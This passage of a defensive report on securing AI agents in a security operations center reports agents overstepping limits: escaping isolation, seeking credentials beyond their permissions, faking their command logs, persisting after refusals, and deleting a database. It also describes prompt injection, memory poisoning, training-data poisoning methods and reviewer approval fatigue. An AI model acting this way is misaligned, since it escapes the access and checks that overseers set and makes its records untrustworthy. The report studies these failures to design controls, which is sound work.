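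Permissions to read are harder to list in advance than permissions to make changes, because an investigator often doesn't know which logs will matter until the first results arrive. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, leaves open how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. One workable compromise is to give the agent narrow access at first and let it request more. If the logs show that an attacker moved to a file server, the agent requests access to that server's records for this case only, and the request is approved or denied by a person or under a fixed rule.

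NIST also warns that an agent with tightly limited permissions may look for software flaws or forgotten credentials that give it more. A security agent has an unusual opportunity to find credentials because its job involves reading logs, which NIST lists among the places where people leave keys and access tokens unprotected. An agent with read-only access might find a key there that lets it make changes. Enforcing the permissions in the table therefore depends partly on keeping secrets out of the logs.

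#### Credentials that expire

Software proves its right to make a request by presenting a credential, often a string of characters called a token. Anyone who copies the simplest kind of token can use it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete.

If a thief steals a key that lasts a year at a random moment, it will work for another six months on average, compared with seven and a half minutes for a token that lasts 15 minutes. That is a big improvement, but the fastest intruder that CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 moved to a second computer in 27 seconds. NIST therefore also points to methods that tie a token to a secret key held by its rightful owner, so that a copied token is useless by itself. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

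None of this stops an attacker who controls the agent through planted text. The agent presents its own valid token, so the attacker does not need to steal one.

#### A check at every call

Suppose the software checks the agent's permissions when the case opens at 02:41 and stores the result. At 03:05 the clerk calls from Lisbon, and an analyst closes the case. At 03:06 the agent, still working from its earlier evidence, locks the account.

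The agencies' scenario for design risks involves the same weakness. A customer-support agent relies on remembered permissions, so an attacker who compromises its scheduling add-on can use account functions that should need a new check each time. The agencies' remedy is a central service that decides on every request. For the payroll agent, the service would check whether this agent may now take this action on this account for this case. It would refuse the request at 03:06 because the case is closed.

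The service cannot assess whether an allowed action is a good idea. It also creates a new point of failure, because if it crashes during an attack, the company has to either block the agent from acting or let it act unchecked. The agencies advise the safer default of stopping and passing the problem to a person. Under that default, an attacker who can crash the service can delay containment, so the analyst on shift needs a way to lock accounts that doesn't depend on the service.

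### Separation, isolation and records

If the same agent reads suspicious text and makes changes, an attacker can use the text to trigger those changes. The Five Eyes agencies suggest dividing the work among an orchestrator, a reader and an "actuator", each with its own permissions. Here, the reader can search the logs but cannot change anything. The actuator can lock accounts but cannot see the logs. It receives only a short form with the case number, account and requested action.

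Ordinary software can check that form. If the account on it differs from the account in the original alert, the software rejects the request, which would protect the colleague whose logins the reader searched by mistake. But if the reader wrongly concludes that the clerk's own login is an attack, the form passes the check and the actuator locks the clerk out. Like the designs against prompt injection, separating the reader from the actuator is better at preventing misdirected actions than mistaken verdicts.

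#### Isolation

Isolation limits which systems the agent can contact. The payroll agent needs to reach the SIEM, the device inventory, the travel record and one function of the account management system. The company can block everything else, including the open internet. A reader misled by planted text then has no direct way to send the clerk's records to the thief.

An agent may be able to escape isolation through any connection it is allowed to use. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet partly through a flaw in the internal package store, which they had permission to use. Even isolation that works perfectly can fail to prevent harm. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents in the UK's hacking test didn't need to escape because they already had internet access, which allowed them to do more than the testers intended. A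 company therefore has to review the access it allows as carefully as the access it blocks.

#### Logs that the agent cannot alter

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on every computer and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to write anywhere in the file system, so it does both, destroying the evidence. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

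The software that executes an agent's tool calls should record them, rather than the agent itself, because a record of what the software executed is much harder to fake than the agent's own account. Some of OpenAI's agents experimented with ways to make the record show one command while a different one ran.

A hash chain makes later tampering visible. A hash function *H* turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry *e* gets a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

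*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ)

If someone alters the entry for 02:55, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, so the company should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else. The chain protects only what the software wrote down, so it can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

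Complete records are also long. The average organisation in the Ponemon study had 4,330 alerts a day, so at five tool calls per alert it would record more than 21,000 calls daily. Nobody will read them all, but people can read the much smaller number that changed something and leave software to search the rest for unusual patterns.

### Limits on actions and a way to undo them

A limit on how many actions an agent can take per hour contains the damage when every other measure has failed. Suppose the payroll agent can lock at most five accounts an hour. If it starts locking every account at 22:00 and nobody notices until 08:00, it will have locked about 50. With no limit, it could have locked every account in the company in a few minutes.

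The same limit slows the agent's response to a real attack. If thieves control 40 accounts, the agent locks five immediately and the last five seven hours later. An attacker who knows the limit could also set off five false alarms and then use a sixth account without the agent locking it. So when the agent reaches its limit, the software should call a person immediately. A limit also can't prevent a single very harmful action, so the agent shouldn't be able to lock administrators at all.

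Some of the agent's actions are easy to reverse. An analyst can unlock the account, but must first confirm by telephone that the request comes from the clerk and not the thief. Software can save a copy of a forwarding rule before the agent removes it, so that it can be restored. Other effects are permanent. If the account is unlocked on Monday, salaries due on Friday will still be late, and the thief will still know the contents of any email already read.

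A company should test how it would reverse an agent's actions before it needs to. For example, it might lock 50 dummy accounts and time how long the night shift takes to restore them. It should also test the case in which the agent has locked out the people who know how to unlock accounts. An emergency account that the agent cannot control solves that problem, as long as someone on shift can get the password.

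The company also needs a plan for when the agent itself goes wrong. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends writing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, because it can take weeks to find out why such a system went wrong. The plan covers who makes decisions during an incident, how to preserve the evidence, and whether to stop the system or keep watching it. For a SOC, it also has to cover who triages alerts while the agent is stopped, because a team that has handed most of its queue to an agent may no longer have enough people to do that work.

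### The data an agent reads

An agent investigating one login can collect an employee's working hours, location, travel plans, devices and perhaps the subjects of private emails. Booth and colleagues say this is why security agents carry a higher risk than agents that manage calendars or draft documents. They also ask how a company should classify data an agent has combined from several sources. The travel record and the login history are each fairly ordinary, but together they reveal when the employee's house is empty.

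The main official source on protecting such data is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 still refers readers to it. One rule in *AI Data Security* is to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so the agent's summary of the payroll case needs as much protection as the logs it is based on.

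*Minimisation* means collecting only what the task requires. The agent needs only two facts: whether the company expected the clerk to be abroad that night, and in which country. A tool that returns just those facts, rather than the clerk's itinerary, protects the clerk and leaves less text for the model to misread.

*Redaction* removes sensitive details from the data that remain. Software can replace passwords and tokens with a marker, and names with codes such as "user-17". Each person's code must stay the same throughout the case, or the agent cannot tell that the login and the forwarding rule belong to one person. The NSA recommends a related technique, masking, which replaces sensitive values with realistic but false ones. Masking suits training data, where the overall pattern matters. In an investigation it could be dangerous, because a realistic false address might look like evidence.

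Redaction software that recognises 99% of the secrets in a log with 1,000 of them will leave ten for the model to read. But strict redaction can remove evidence. The outside address in the forwarding rule is personal data, and it is also the best sign of theft in the case. The company could let the model see only the part after the @ sign, which shows that the address is outside the company, and let a person see the rest.

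### The data it sends to a model provider

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's computers, and each request to the model includes the record of the investigation so far. In the payroll investigation, the agent makes five tool calls and then stops, which takes six requests. If the software resends everything, it sends the result of the first search five times, the second result four times, and so on, for 15 copies in total. Removing a detail from the first search's result therefore keeps it out of five requests.

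The NSA recommends encrypting data in transit, in storage and during processing. Encryption in transit stops outsiders from reading the requests, but the provider normally has to decrypt them to run the model. After that, the company relies on the contract, which sets how long the provider keeps requests, who at the provider can read them, whether it trains on them and in which country it stores them. These promises are hard to verify from outside. Because the clerk works in Dublin, European data-protection law also applies, and it requires the company to limit what data it collects and how long it keeps that data.

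The alternative is to run an open model on the company's own computers. Triage would not necessarily be worse, but small open models varied widely in ALERT-BENCH, so the company would have to test the model it plans to use. It would also have to secure the computers that run the model.

### The data it keeps

An agent's memory may hold notes such as "this employee visits Lisbon every spring", and its document store may hold playbooks and old cases. An attacker who can read them can learn what the company regards as normal, and one who can change them can influence every later investigation. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, counts memory poisoning among the ten main risks of agents.

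If the thief's mailbox rule has led the agent to save a false note that the security team approves of outside forwarding, a record of the note's origin would show that it came from the name of a mailbox rule in this case and that nobody had confirmed it. Software can then withhold notes drawn from text that an outsider could have written. When an analyst discovers the theft, the company can use the same record to delete everything the agent learned from the case and recheck the alerts it closed using those notes.

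Integrity checks, such as hashes and digital signatures, show whether a note has changed since it was saved. They give no protection here, because the agent itself saved the false note with a valid signature.

Retention limits reduce both the privacy risk and the time a poisoned note can influence the agent. If notes expire after 90 days, the thief's note works for at most 90 days. But the note about the yearly spring trip to Lisbon will also expire long before the next spring. It makes more sense to leave such facts in the travel system, where the agent can look them up, than to keep a second copy that nobody maintains.

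Deletion also conflicts with keeping a complete history. The NSA recommends recording the origin of data in a ledger that people can add to but not delete from, yet it acknowledges that an organisation may need to delete old material. A company can do both by keeping personal details outside the ledger and recording in it only that a note existed, where it came from and when someone deleted it.

### The data that trained the model

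Attackers can also poison the data from which a model learns. The NSA describes two inexpensive methods.

- **Split-view poisoning** exploits datasets that consist of a list of web addresses. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have let them expire. An attacker buys the domains and changes the content, and anyone who downloads the dataset later gets something different from what its curators saw. Buying enough of a dataset for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60.
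- **Frontrunning poisoning** exploits sites that publish copies of themselves on a known schedule, as Wikipedia does twice a month. An attacker edits pages just before the copy, so that the false text gets in before volunteers can remove it. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

Hashes work well against split-view poisoning because the new content no longer matches the hash that the curators recorded. They don't help against frontrunning, where the false text is already on the page when the site makes the official copy. To counter frontrunning, Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order or freeze edits until somebody has reviewed them.

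These figures show that poisoning a large dataset is cheap, but to make a security agent miss an attack, the false text would also have to survive the developer's filtering and change the model's behaviour on the right kind of alert. A company that buys a model can do little about this directly. The NSA suggests asking the provider to certify that its training data contain no known compromised material, but this would not rule out undiscovered compromises. The company would learn more by staging attacks on its own network, although a poisoned model might fail only on a trigger that the test didn't include.

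A company that trains a model on its own old cases has more control and more responsibility. If an agent closed the payroll alert by mistake, that case enters the training data as an example of harmless activity. The NSA recommends that whoever revises training data sign the revision, so that if an attacker takes over an analyst's account, the company can find every label the account changed. It also suggests combining several models, since poisoned data may affect only some of them, but this helps only if the models were trained on different data.

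Models also get worse with no attacker involved, because the data they receive changes after training. The NSA calls this data drift. Its rule of thumb is that gradual decline suggests drift and sudden change suggests an attack, but this is unreliable. One of the NSA's own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be a sudden change. A check for logins more than 500 miles apart would start flagging logins just over 500 kilometres (311 miles) apart. An attacker could also poison the data slowly.

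### What OWASP and NIST add

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) appeared in December 2025, five months before the Five Eyes guidance. It reports that hundreds of people contributed to it and that a board of experts reviewed it. It names a real incident for six of the ten risks. The table's pairing of the OWASP list with the Five Eyes categories is approximate.

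| OWASP risk | Incident named | Closest Five Eyes category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | Behaviour |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | Structural |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None | Privilege |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit | Structural |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | Design and configuration |
| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack | Behaviour |
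| Insecure communication between agents | None | Structural |
| Cascading failures | None | Structural |
| Exploitation of people's trust in agents | None | Behaviour |
| Rogue agents | Replit | Behaviour |

OWASP's list is more specific about attacks than the Five Eyes agencies' categories, so it is the better starting point for testing an agent. However, it has no entry for missing or unclear records, which the agencies put in a separate category. The agencies use "rogue agent" mainly for an agent that an attacker has compromised, while OWASP uses it for agents that misbehave on their own, like the one that deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

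The incidents show what can happen, but not how often, and classifying them takes some judgement. OWASP lists the Amazon Q case under tool misuse, but it would fit just as well under supply chain because the attack came through a software extension.

NIST's work may be the most useful for a company that wants detailed instructions, but much of it is unfinished. The wider programme began on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, and NIST accepted comments on it until April. NIST drew on the replies for its August post and published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), in October. It also plans to update its advice on responding to attacks on AI systems, according to its slides on *AI Incident Response*.

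NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to different kinds of AI. In January 2026, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) scheduled the volume on agents last and gave 2027 as the expected completion date for the series. In October, NIST renamed the project to comply with an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government documents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed agents among its proposed use cases. A company deploying an agent now will have to work from the general advice.

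### Tests and expert judgement

The Five Eyes agencies recommend their measures without presenting test results. They also say that current evaluations are so limited that it is "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably. The advice may still be right, but some of it has much better support than the rest.

Hashes and signatures are the best-supported protections, because they rely on mathematics that specialists have tried to break for decades. They detect changes made by any kind of program. Separate identities, expiring credentials and narrow permissions have a long record in ordinary software. NIST notes that stolen and long-lived tokens have been the root cause of many serious incidents, and a token works the same way whether an agent or a conventional program holds it. But nobody can infer from that record how often an agent will find a way around its permissions.

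The CaMeL experiment directly supports separating the reading of untrusted text from the choice of actions, though only on everyday tasks. Limiting which alerts a model may close also helped in Canale's simulations. Isolation has a mixed record in real incidents. It failed at OpenAI, and in the UK test it held but did not prevent harm.

Other recommendations rest mainly on judgement. One is the agencies' suggestion that several agents approve actions of moderate risk and that a person also approve the riskiest. There is reason to doubt this, because agents accepted each other's errors in ALERT-BENCH and each other's permission at OpenAI. A company therefore shouldn't treat agreement between agents as a substitute for a person's approval.

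Complete designs for autonomous defence can also look better established than they are. *Agentic AI Cybersecurity Framework* (Kebande, 2026) proposes layers for perception, reasoning, decisions, action and learning, with human oversight of critical decisions. The design is sensible, but the paper illustrates it with an imagined intrusion and leaves a working version to future research.

A company can test many of these measures on its own system in a day. It can present an expired token, try to delete a log entry using the agent's identity, request a sixth lockout within the hour and plant an instruction in a mailbox rule. Passing these tests shows that the measures work as configured, but an agent might still try something the company hasn't thought of.

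### Low-risk tasks and powerful access

The Five Eyes agencies' restriction of agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with incident response. The payroll agent has to read about an employee's movements, and it has limited use in an emergency if it cannot lock an account.

The guidance is not entirely consistent on this point. It also recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions and human approval before an agent carries them out, and neither would be necessary if agents never took such actions. The restriction is best read as a starting position. In their conclusion, the agencies advise beginning with low-risk tasks and being cautious while security practices, evaluations and standards mature.

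In a notice on 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said agents could be a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for security. It advised them to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope only as confidence in it grows. It also said that people should approve high-impact or sensitive actions, and that organisations should be able to review what an agent has done and reverse it where necessary.

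The payroll agent could start by only gathering evidence. Later, it could prepare lockouts that an analyst has to approve. Eventually, it could lock ordinary accounts itself, but never administrator accounts, for 30 minutes at a time while an analyst checks the case.

The Directorate does not say how much evidence justifies moving from one stage to the next, but simple statistics give a rough idea. If each of an agent's proposals is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* in a row are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 300 correct proposals in a row, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At two proposals a day, that takes five months. The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so the count restarts when the vendor supplies a new model, and the estimate does not cover cases an attacker designs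 to fool the agent.

This gradual approach deals better with powerful access than with sensitive data. A company can reverse a wrong lockout by unlocking the account, but it cannot retrieve an employee's records once they have leaked. It therefore needs redaction and narrow searches from the first stage, when the agent can only read. These measures also make the restriction to non-sensitive tasks less limiting. For example, an agent can escalate the payroll alert without reading any messages if it sees a code in place of a name, an unfamiliar device, no expected trip and a new rule that forwards email outside the company.

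## When human review is needed and how well it works

Requiring an analyst to approve every account lockout prevents a mistaken one only if the analyst notices the mistake. People can also check an agent's work while it acts or after it has finished. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend review before, during and after an agent's actions, though later review can prevent less of the harm.

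### Review before, during and after an action

| Kind of review | On the payroll alert | What it can still prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The agent proposes the lockout at 02:55 and waits for an analyst | The whole of a mistaken action | Whatever the thief does while the request waits |
| Supervision during action | The agent starts locking accounts while an analyst watches | The later steps of a mistaken action | The first step, and any step faster than the analyst's reaction |
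| Review afterwards | An analyst reads the case at 09:00 and can unlock the account | Further harm from a reversible action, and a repeat of the mistake | Harm that has already happened |

Approval is the strongest of the three, but refusing a request may not stop the agent. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one person described refusing several requests while the agent kept trying other approaches, and could no longer tell whether the agent respected the limit. A refusal blocks only one tool call, so the software also needs a way to stop the whole task.

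Supervision suits slow work, such as restoring a server over an hour. If an agent makes a change every two seconds and the analyst takes 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, 15 changes go through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that watching in real time can catch mistakes early but often demands more than people can keep up with.

Review afterwards depends on how soon somebody looks. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach.

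Requiring human approval also doesn't help when the agent misses an attack. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so analysts see only the ones it classifies as malicious. They can correct its false positives, but they don't see the malicious emails it closed by mistake.

### The argument for acting without approval

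The argument for letting an agent act first has four premises:

1. Attacks move faster than people can respond.
2. Waiting for a person is therefore costly.
3. The agent is accurate enough to act on its own judgement.
4. A person can undo a wrong action.

An analyst can't approve a lockout in time to stop an intruder who reaches a second computer in 27 seconds. The average intruder takes 29 minutes, according to CrowdStrike, which leaves enough time for an analyst who answers within five. But requests queue, and if ten others are waiting and each takes five minutes, the answer comes after nearly an hour. Human review is therefore often too slow at night or in a small security operations center (SOC), though more staff or fewer requests would make this less common.

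**Risks of delay.** The payroll thief set up the forwarding rule 11 minutes after logging in, so a lockout at 02:45 would have prevented it. Waiting ten minutes after that would probably do little harm, but waiting until morning would give the thief hours to read old emails. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting on a wrong classification, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky, though the two may have had different actions in mind.

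The premise about accuracy has the least support. If only one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, AIDA would lock out about 12 innocent users for every intruder. A SOC manager in the same interviews described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. An agent that made this error and had permission to isolate servers could have interrupted the backups every night.

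**Reversal.** An analyst can unlock an account or reconnect a server in minutes, but that does not recover the orders a shop lost while its server was offline. The same manager worried about a system wrongly blocking a business partner's domain.

The argument for letting an agent act without human review is good for low-harm, reversible actions when nobody is available to approve them. How strong the evidence must be depends on the harm that acting or waiting could cause.

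### A rule for acting at once

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the extra loss from waiting if it is, and *C* the cost of the action if it is a mistake. Suppose for now that a person who gets the request always decides correctly. The average losses are then:

Acting at once: (1 − *p*)*C*

Waiting: *pD*

Acting at once is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *pD*, which rearranges to

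*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

The table uses invented but plausible costs, with *D* at $50,000.

| Action | Cost if mistaken | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop | $500 | 1% |
| Block a critical server's outgoing connections | $10,000 | 17% |
| Shut the server down | $200,000 | 80% |

The laptop threshold can save money even when most of the isolations are mistakes. If an agent isolates 100 laptops that each have a 5% chance of being under attack, it will on average make 95 mistakes, which cost $47,500, and save $250,000 by acting early on the other five.

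The middle row shows that a company can lower the threshold by choosing a milder action. Faster review raises the threshold. If an analyst is on shift and a short wait would cost only $10,000, it rises to 5% for the laptop and 95% for shutting down the server. An agent should therefore have less freedom to act without review when people are available to respond.

#### When the estimate of *p* is wrong

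AIDA's precision of 94.8% on its main test would justify shutting down the server. At one attack per 1,000 alerts, its precision is only 8%, and the only action in the table that this justifies is isolating a laptop. If a company used the benchmark precision as *p* at that attack rate, about 11 of every 12 server shutdowns would be mistakes.

An agent's stated confidence is not a reliable guide unless somebody has compared it with outcomes, for instance by checking whether 90% of the cases it rated at 90% were real attacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes matching the confidence signals that analysts see to the decisions they have to make, but its planned test with 40 people has not yet taken place. Errors in the estimate matter less when the action causes little disruption. If the agent estimated an 8% chance of a real attack and the true figure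 were 2%, isolating the laptop would still be right.

#### When harm is irreversible

The rule treats *C* as an average, which rare disasters can dominate. If one mistaken shutdown in 100 also destroys data worth $30 million, the average cost rises from $200,000 to $500,000 and the threshold from 80% to 91%. The average still understates the risk to a company that could not survive the loss. In a hospital, where a shutdown could injure patients, money is a poor measure of the harm.

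#### When one error repeats

Suppose a faulty detection rule flags 2,000 laptops at once. Each isolation passes the 1% test by itself, but together the mistakes cost at least $1 million. If all the alerts point to a single supposed attack with *D* at $50,000, the correct threshold for isolating all the laptops is 95%. The company should therefore apply the threshold rule to the combined effect of everything the agent can do before a person reviews it. The 2024 CrowdStrike update caused its damage by repeating one error on millions of machines.

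#### When the attacker wants the action

An attacker with a list of stolen passwords could log in to every payroll account from abroad on the night before payday. The attack is real, so *p* is close to 1 and an agent following the rule would lock every account, which may be what the attacker wants. A person who recognised the pattern might require new passwords and leave the staff able to work. In such a case, the action costs *C* even though the attack is real, so acting at once is better only if *pD* exceeds *C*. With the costs in the table, shutting down the server would never meet this condition.

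### What SOC practitioners worry about

The rule also depended on the reviewer deciding correctly, which people who work in SOCs doubt. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. They rated five risks of using language models: hallucination (invented or inaccurate output), bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance.

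Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, above hallucination, mainly because it could let attacks through. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A few practitioners admitted they did not always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and persuasive explanations, and said that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI system. A SOC manager explained that when the tool works well, someone skips one review and then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to delegate to it.

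Bias worried the practitioners much less. Many dismissed it, and one argued that a technical system has no bias unless somebody builds it in. The experiments with malware detectors contradict this, because the detectors learned which app store a program came from without anyone intending it. One security engineer worried that a model might favour common threats over rare, sophisticated ones, but felt unable to act because the vendor controls the training data. The practitioners had seen bias mainly in phishing detection, where models flagged messages for broken English. Their lack of concern is weak evidence that bias is rare, because reviewers who don't expect it have little reason to look for it.

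A majority wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That protects against missed attacks but gives tired reviewers more to check.

The interviews record opinions and do not measure how often over-reliance causes harm. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, and the interviewers had named over-reliance as a risk before asking for ratings. Experiments provide better evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

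### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output without checking it. Liu and Gao distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving the lockout of an innocent clerk. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

#### Approving a dangerous command

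Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of human review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they approved or refused an agent's requests. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, a program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

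The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring commands to pass both checks would therefore have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the agent and published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to protect, so an analyst guarding their own company's server would probably refuse more often. Even so, a refusal rate this low is strong evidence that an approval button alone is not a safeguard.

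The decision rule can take account of imperfect reviewers. If a reviewer stops a share *q* of mistaken actions and approves every correct one, acting at once is better when

*p* > *qC* / (*qC* + *D*)

With *q* at 13.6%, the threshold for shutting down the server falls from 80% to 35%. This is a poor reason to give the agent more freedom, because the company would gain far more by improving the review than by removing it. If *p* is 50%, acting at once costs $100,000 on average, compared with $111,400 for waiting for the weak reviewer and $25,000 for waiting for a perfect one.

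#### Help with security decisions

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 people on identifying phishing emails and 24 on identifying network intrusions, with and without help from a language model. None was a professional security analyst. The help reduced false positives on the emails and false negatives on the intrusions. But participants accepted answers more readily when the model sounded certain, whether or not it was right. The size of these effects is uncertain because each person judged only three emails or two network samples with help, and the models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

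Ndichu and colleagues report a larger trial by Microsoft in which 149 novice analysts worked 25.9% faster and 7% more accurately with its Security Copilot. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the participants knew when they had help.

An assistant can improve people's average results even when they have a heavy automation bias. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and a novice working alone is right 70% of the time, a novice who accepts every answer improves from 70% to 90% while catching none of the assistant's mistakes. To learn whether its reviewers catch mistakes, a company has to measure how they respond when the agent is wrong.

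Reviewers also need to see the evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often omitted critical details or contained errors.

#### Evidence from outside security

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they had to understand the task's rules to spot. A reviewer in a security operations center may likewise notice a misspelled account name but miss that company policy allows the forwarding the agent proposes to remove.

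Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. This suggests that a SOC should make refusing a request as easy as approving it. Requiring a written reason to refuse but only one click to approve favours approval. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

Experts working on familiar tasks seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy items an estimated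 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Neither comparison shows whether training, motivation or something else made the difference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

#### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a system too little. Beck and colleagues found that participants with a more negative view of AI changed more of the AI's correct suggestions. The researchers also cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall.

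An agent's record therefore affects how analysts review its requests. They learn to approve when 97 out of 100 requests have been good. When only 8 out of 100 proposed lockouts have been right, they learn to refuse, and may well refuse one that would have stopped an attacker.

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which Liu and Gao report reduces over-reliance. The analyst would look at the unfamiliar device, the missing trip and the forwarding rule, and decide whether to lock the account before seeing the agent's proposal. This takes longer, which limits how many requests one person can review. Explanations are less dependable, because they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise can increase over-reliance.

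### Hundreds of requests a day

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. They could do so without being careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. A stronger sign of carelessness is that 62% of users have turned the requests off or told the software to stop asking about some commands. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. An analyst may therefore review the payroll case better by approving one plan for the investigation than by approving each search.

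*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, while only 49% can audit every action. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least 21% let agents act without approval and cannot audit everything those agents do.

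Suppose a SOC does require approval, and one analyst spends four hours of each shift on it.

| Requests per day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 24 | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 300 | 48 seconds |
| 600 | 24 seconds |

If each request takes the ten minutes SANS allowed for investigating an alert, an analyst can review only 24 in four hours. With 300 requests, the analyst has 48 seconds for each. After their first few attempts, participants in the emissions experiment averaged 48 seconds to check one figure in one table. In that time, an analyst can read the payroll request but probably cannot also check the travel record and call the clerk.

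Reviewers also get tired. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can therefore make a system less safe.

Those two rates give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose one dangerous request appears at random among 300, and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests in the first 50 and 5% after that. The chance of catching it is

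(50 × 0.17 + 250 × 0.05) / 300 = 7%

If software passes only 20 of the requests to the reviewer, the reviewer's chance of catching the dangerous one rises to 17%, provided it is among those 20. Filtering therefore improves the overall chance of catching it if the software selects the dangerous request more than about 41% of the time. Even with a perfect filter, the reviewer would still miss 83% of dangerous requests, so the company also has to improve the review itself.

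Showing reviewers what an action would do is a promising improvement. For the payroll account, the request could state that the lockout will end two sessions and stop the clerk from submitting Friday's salaries. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, hypothesizes that such previews lead to closer review and better decisions, but leaves this for later studies to test. A SOC could test it by inserting harmless fake requests that a careful analyst should refuse and counting how many are approved.

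Developers should also be cautious about letting agents learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may repeatedly approve actions because they are tired or under pressure to finish. An agent that treats these hurried approvals as a preference may stop asking about the actions that most need review.

### Who should decide when an agent needs approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Their examples of such actions include resetting a system and deleting critical records. They recommend classifying actions in advance by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

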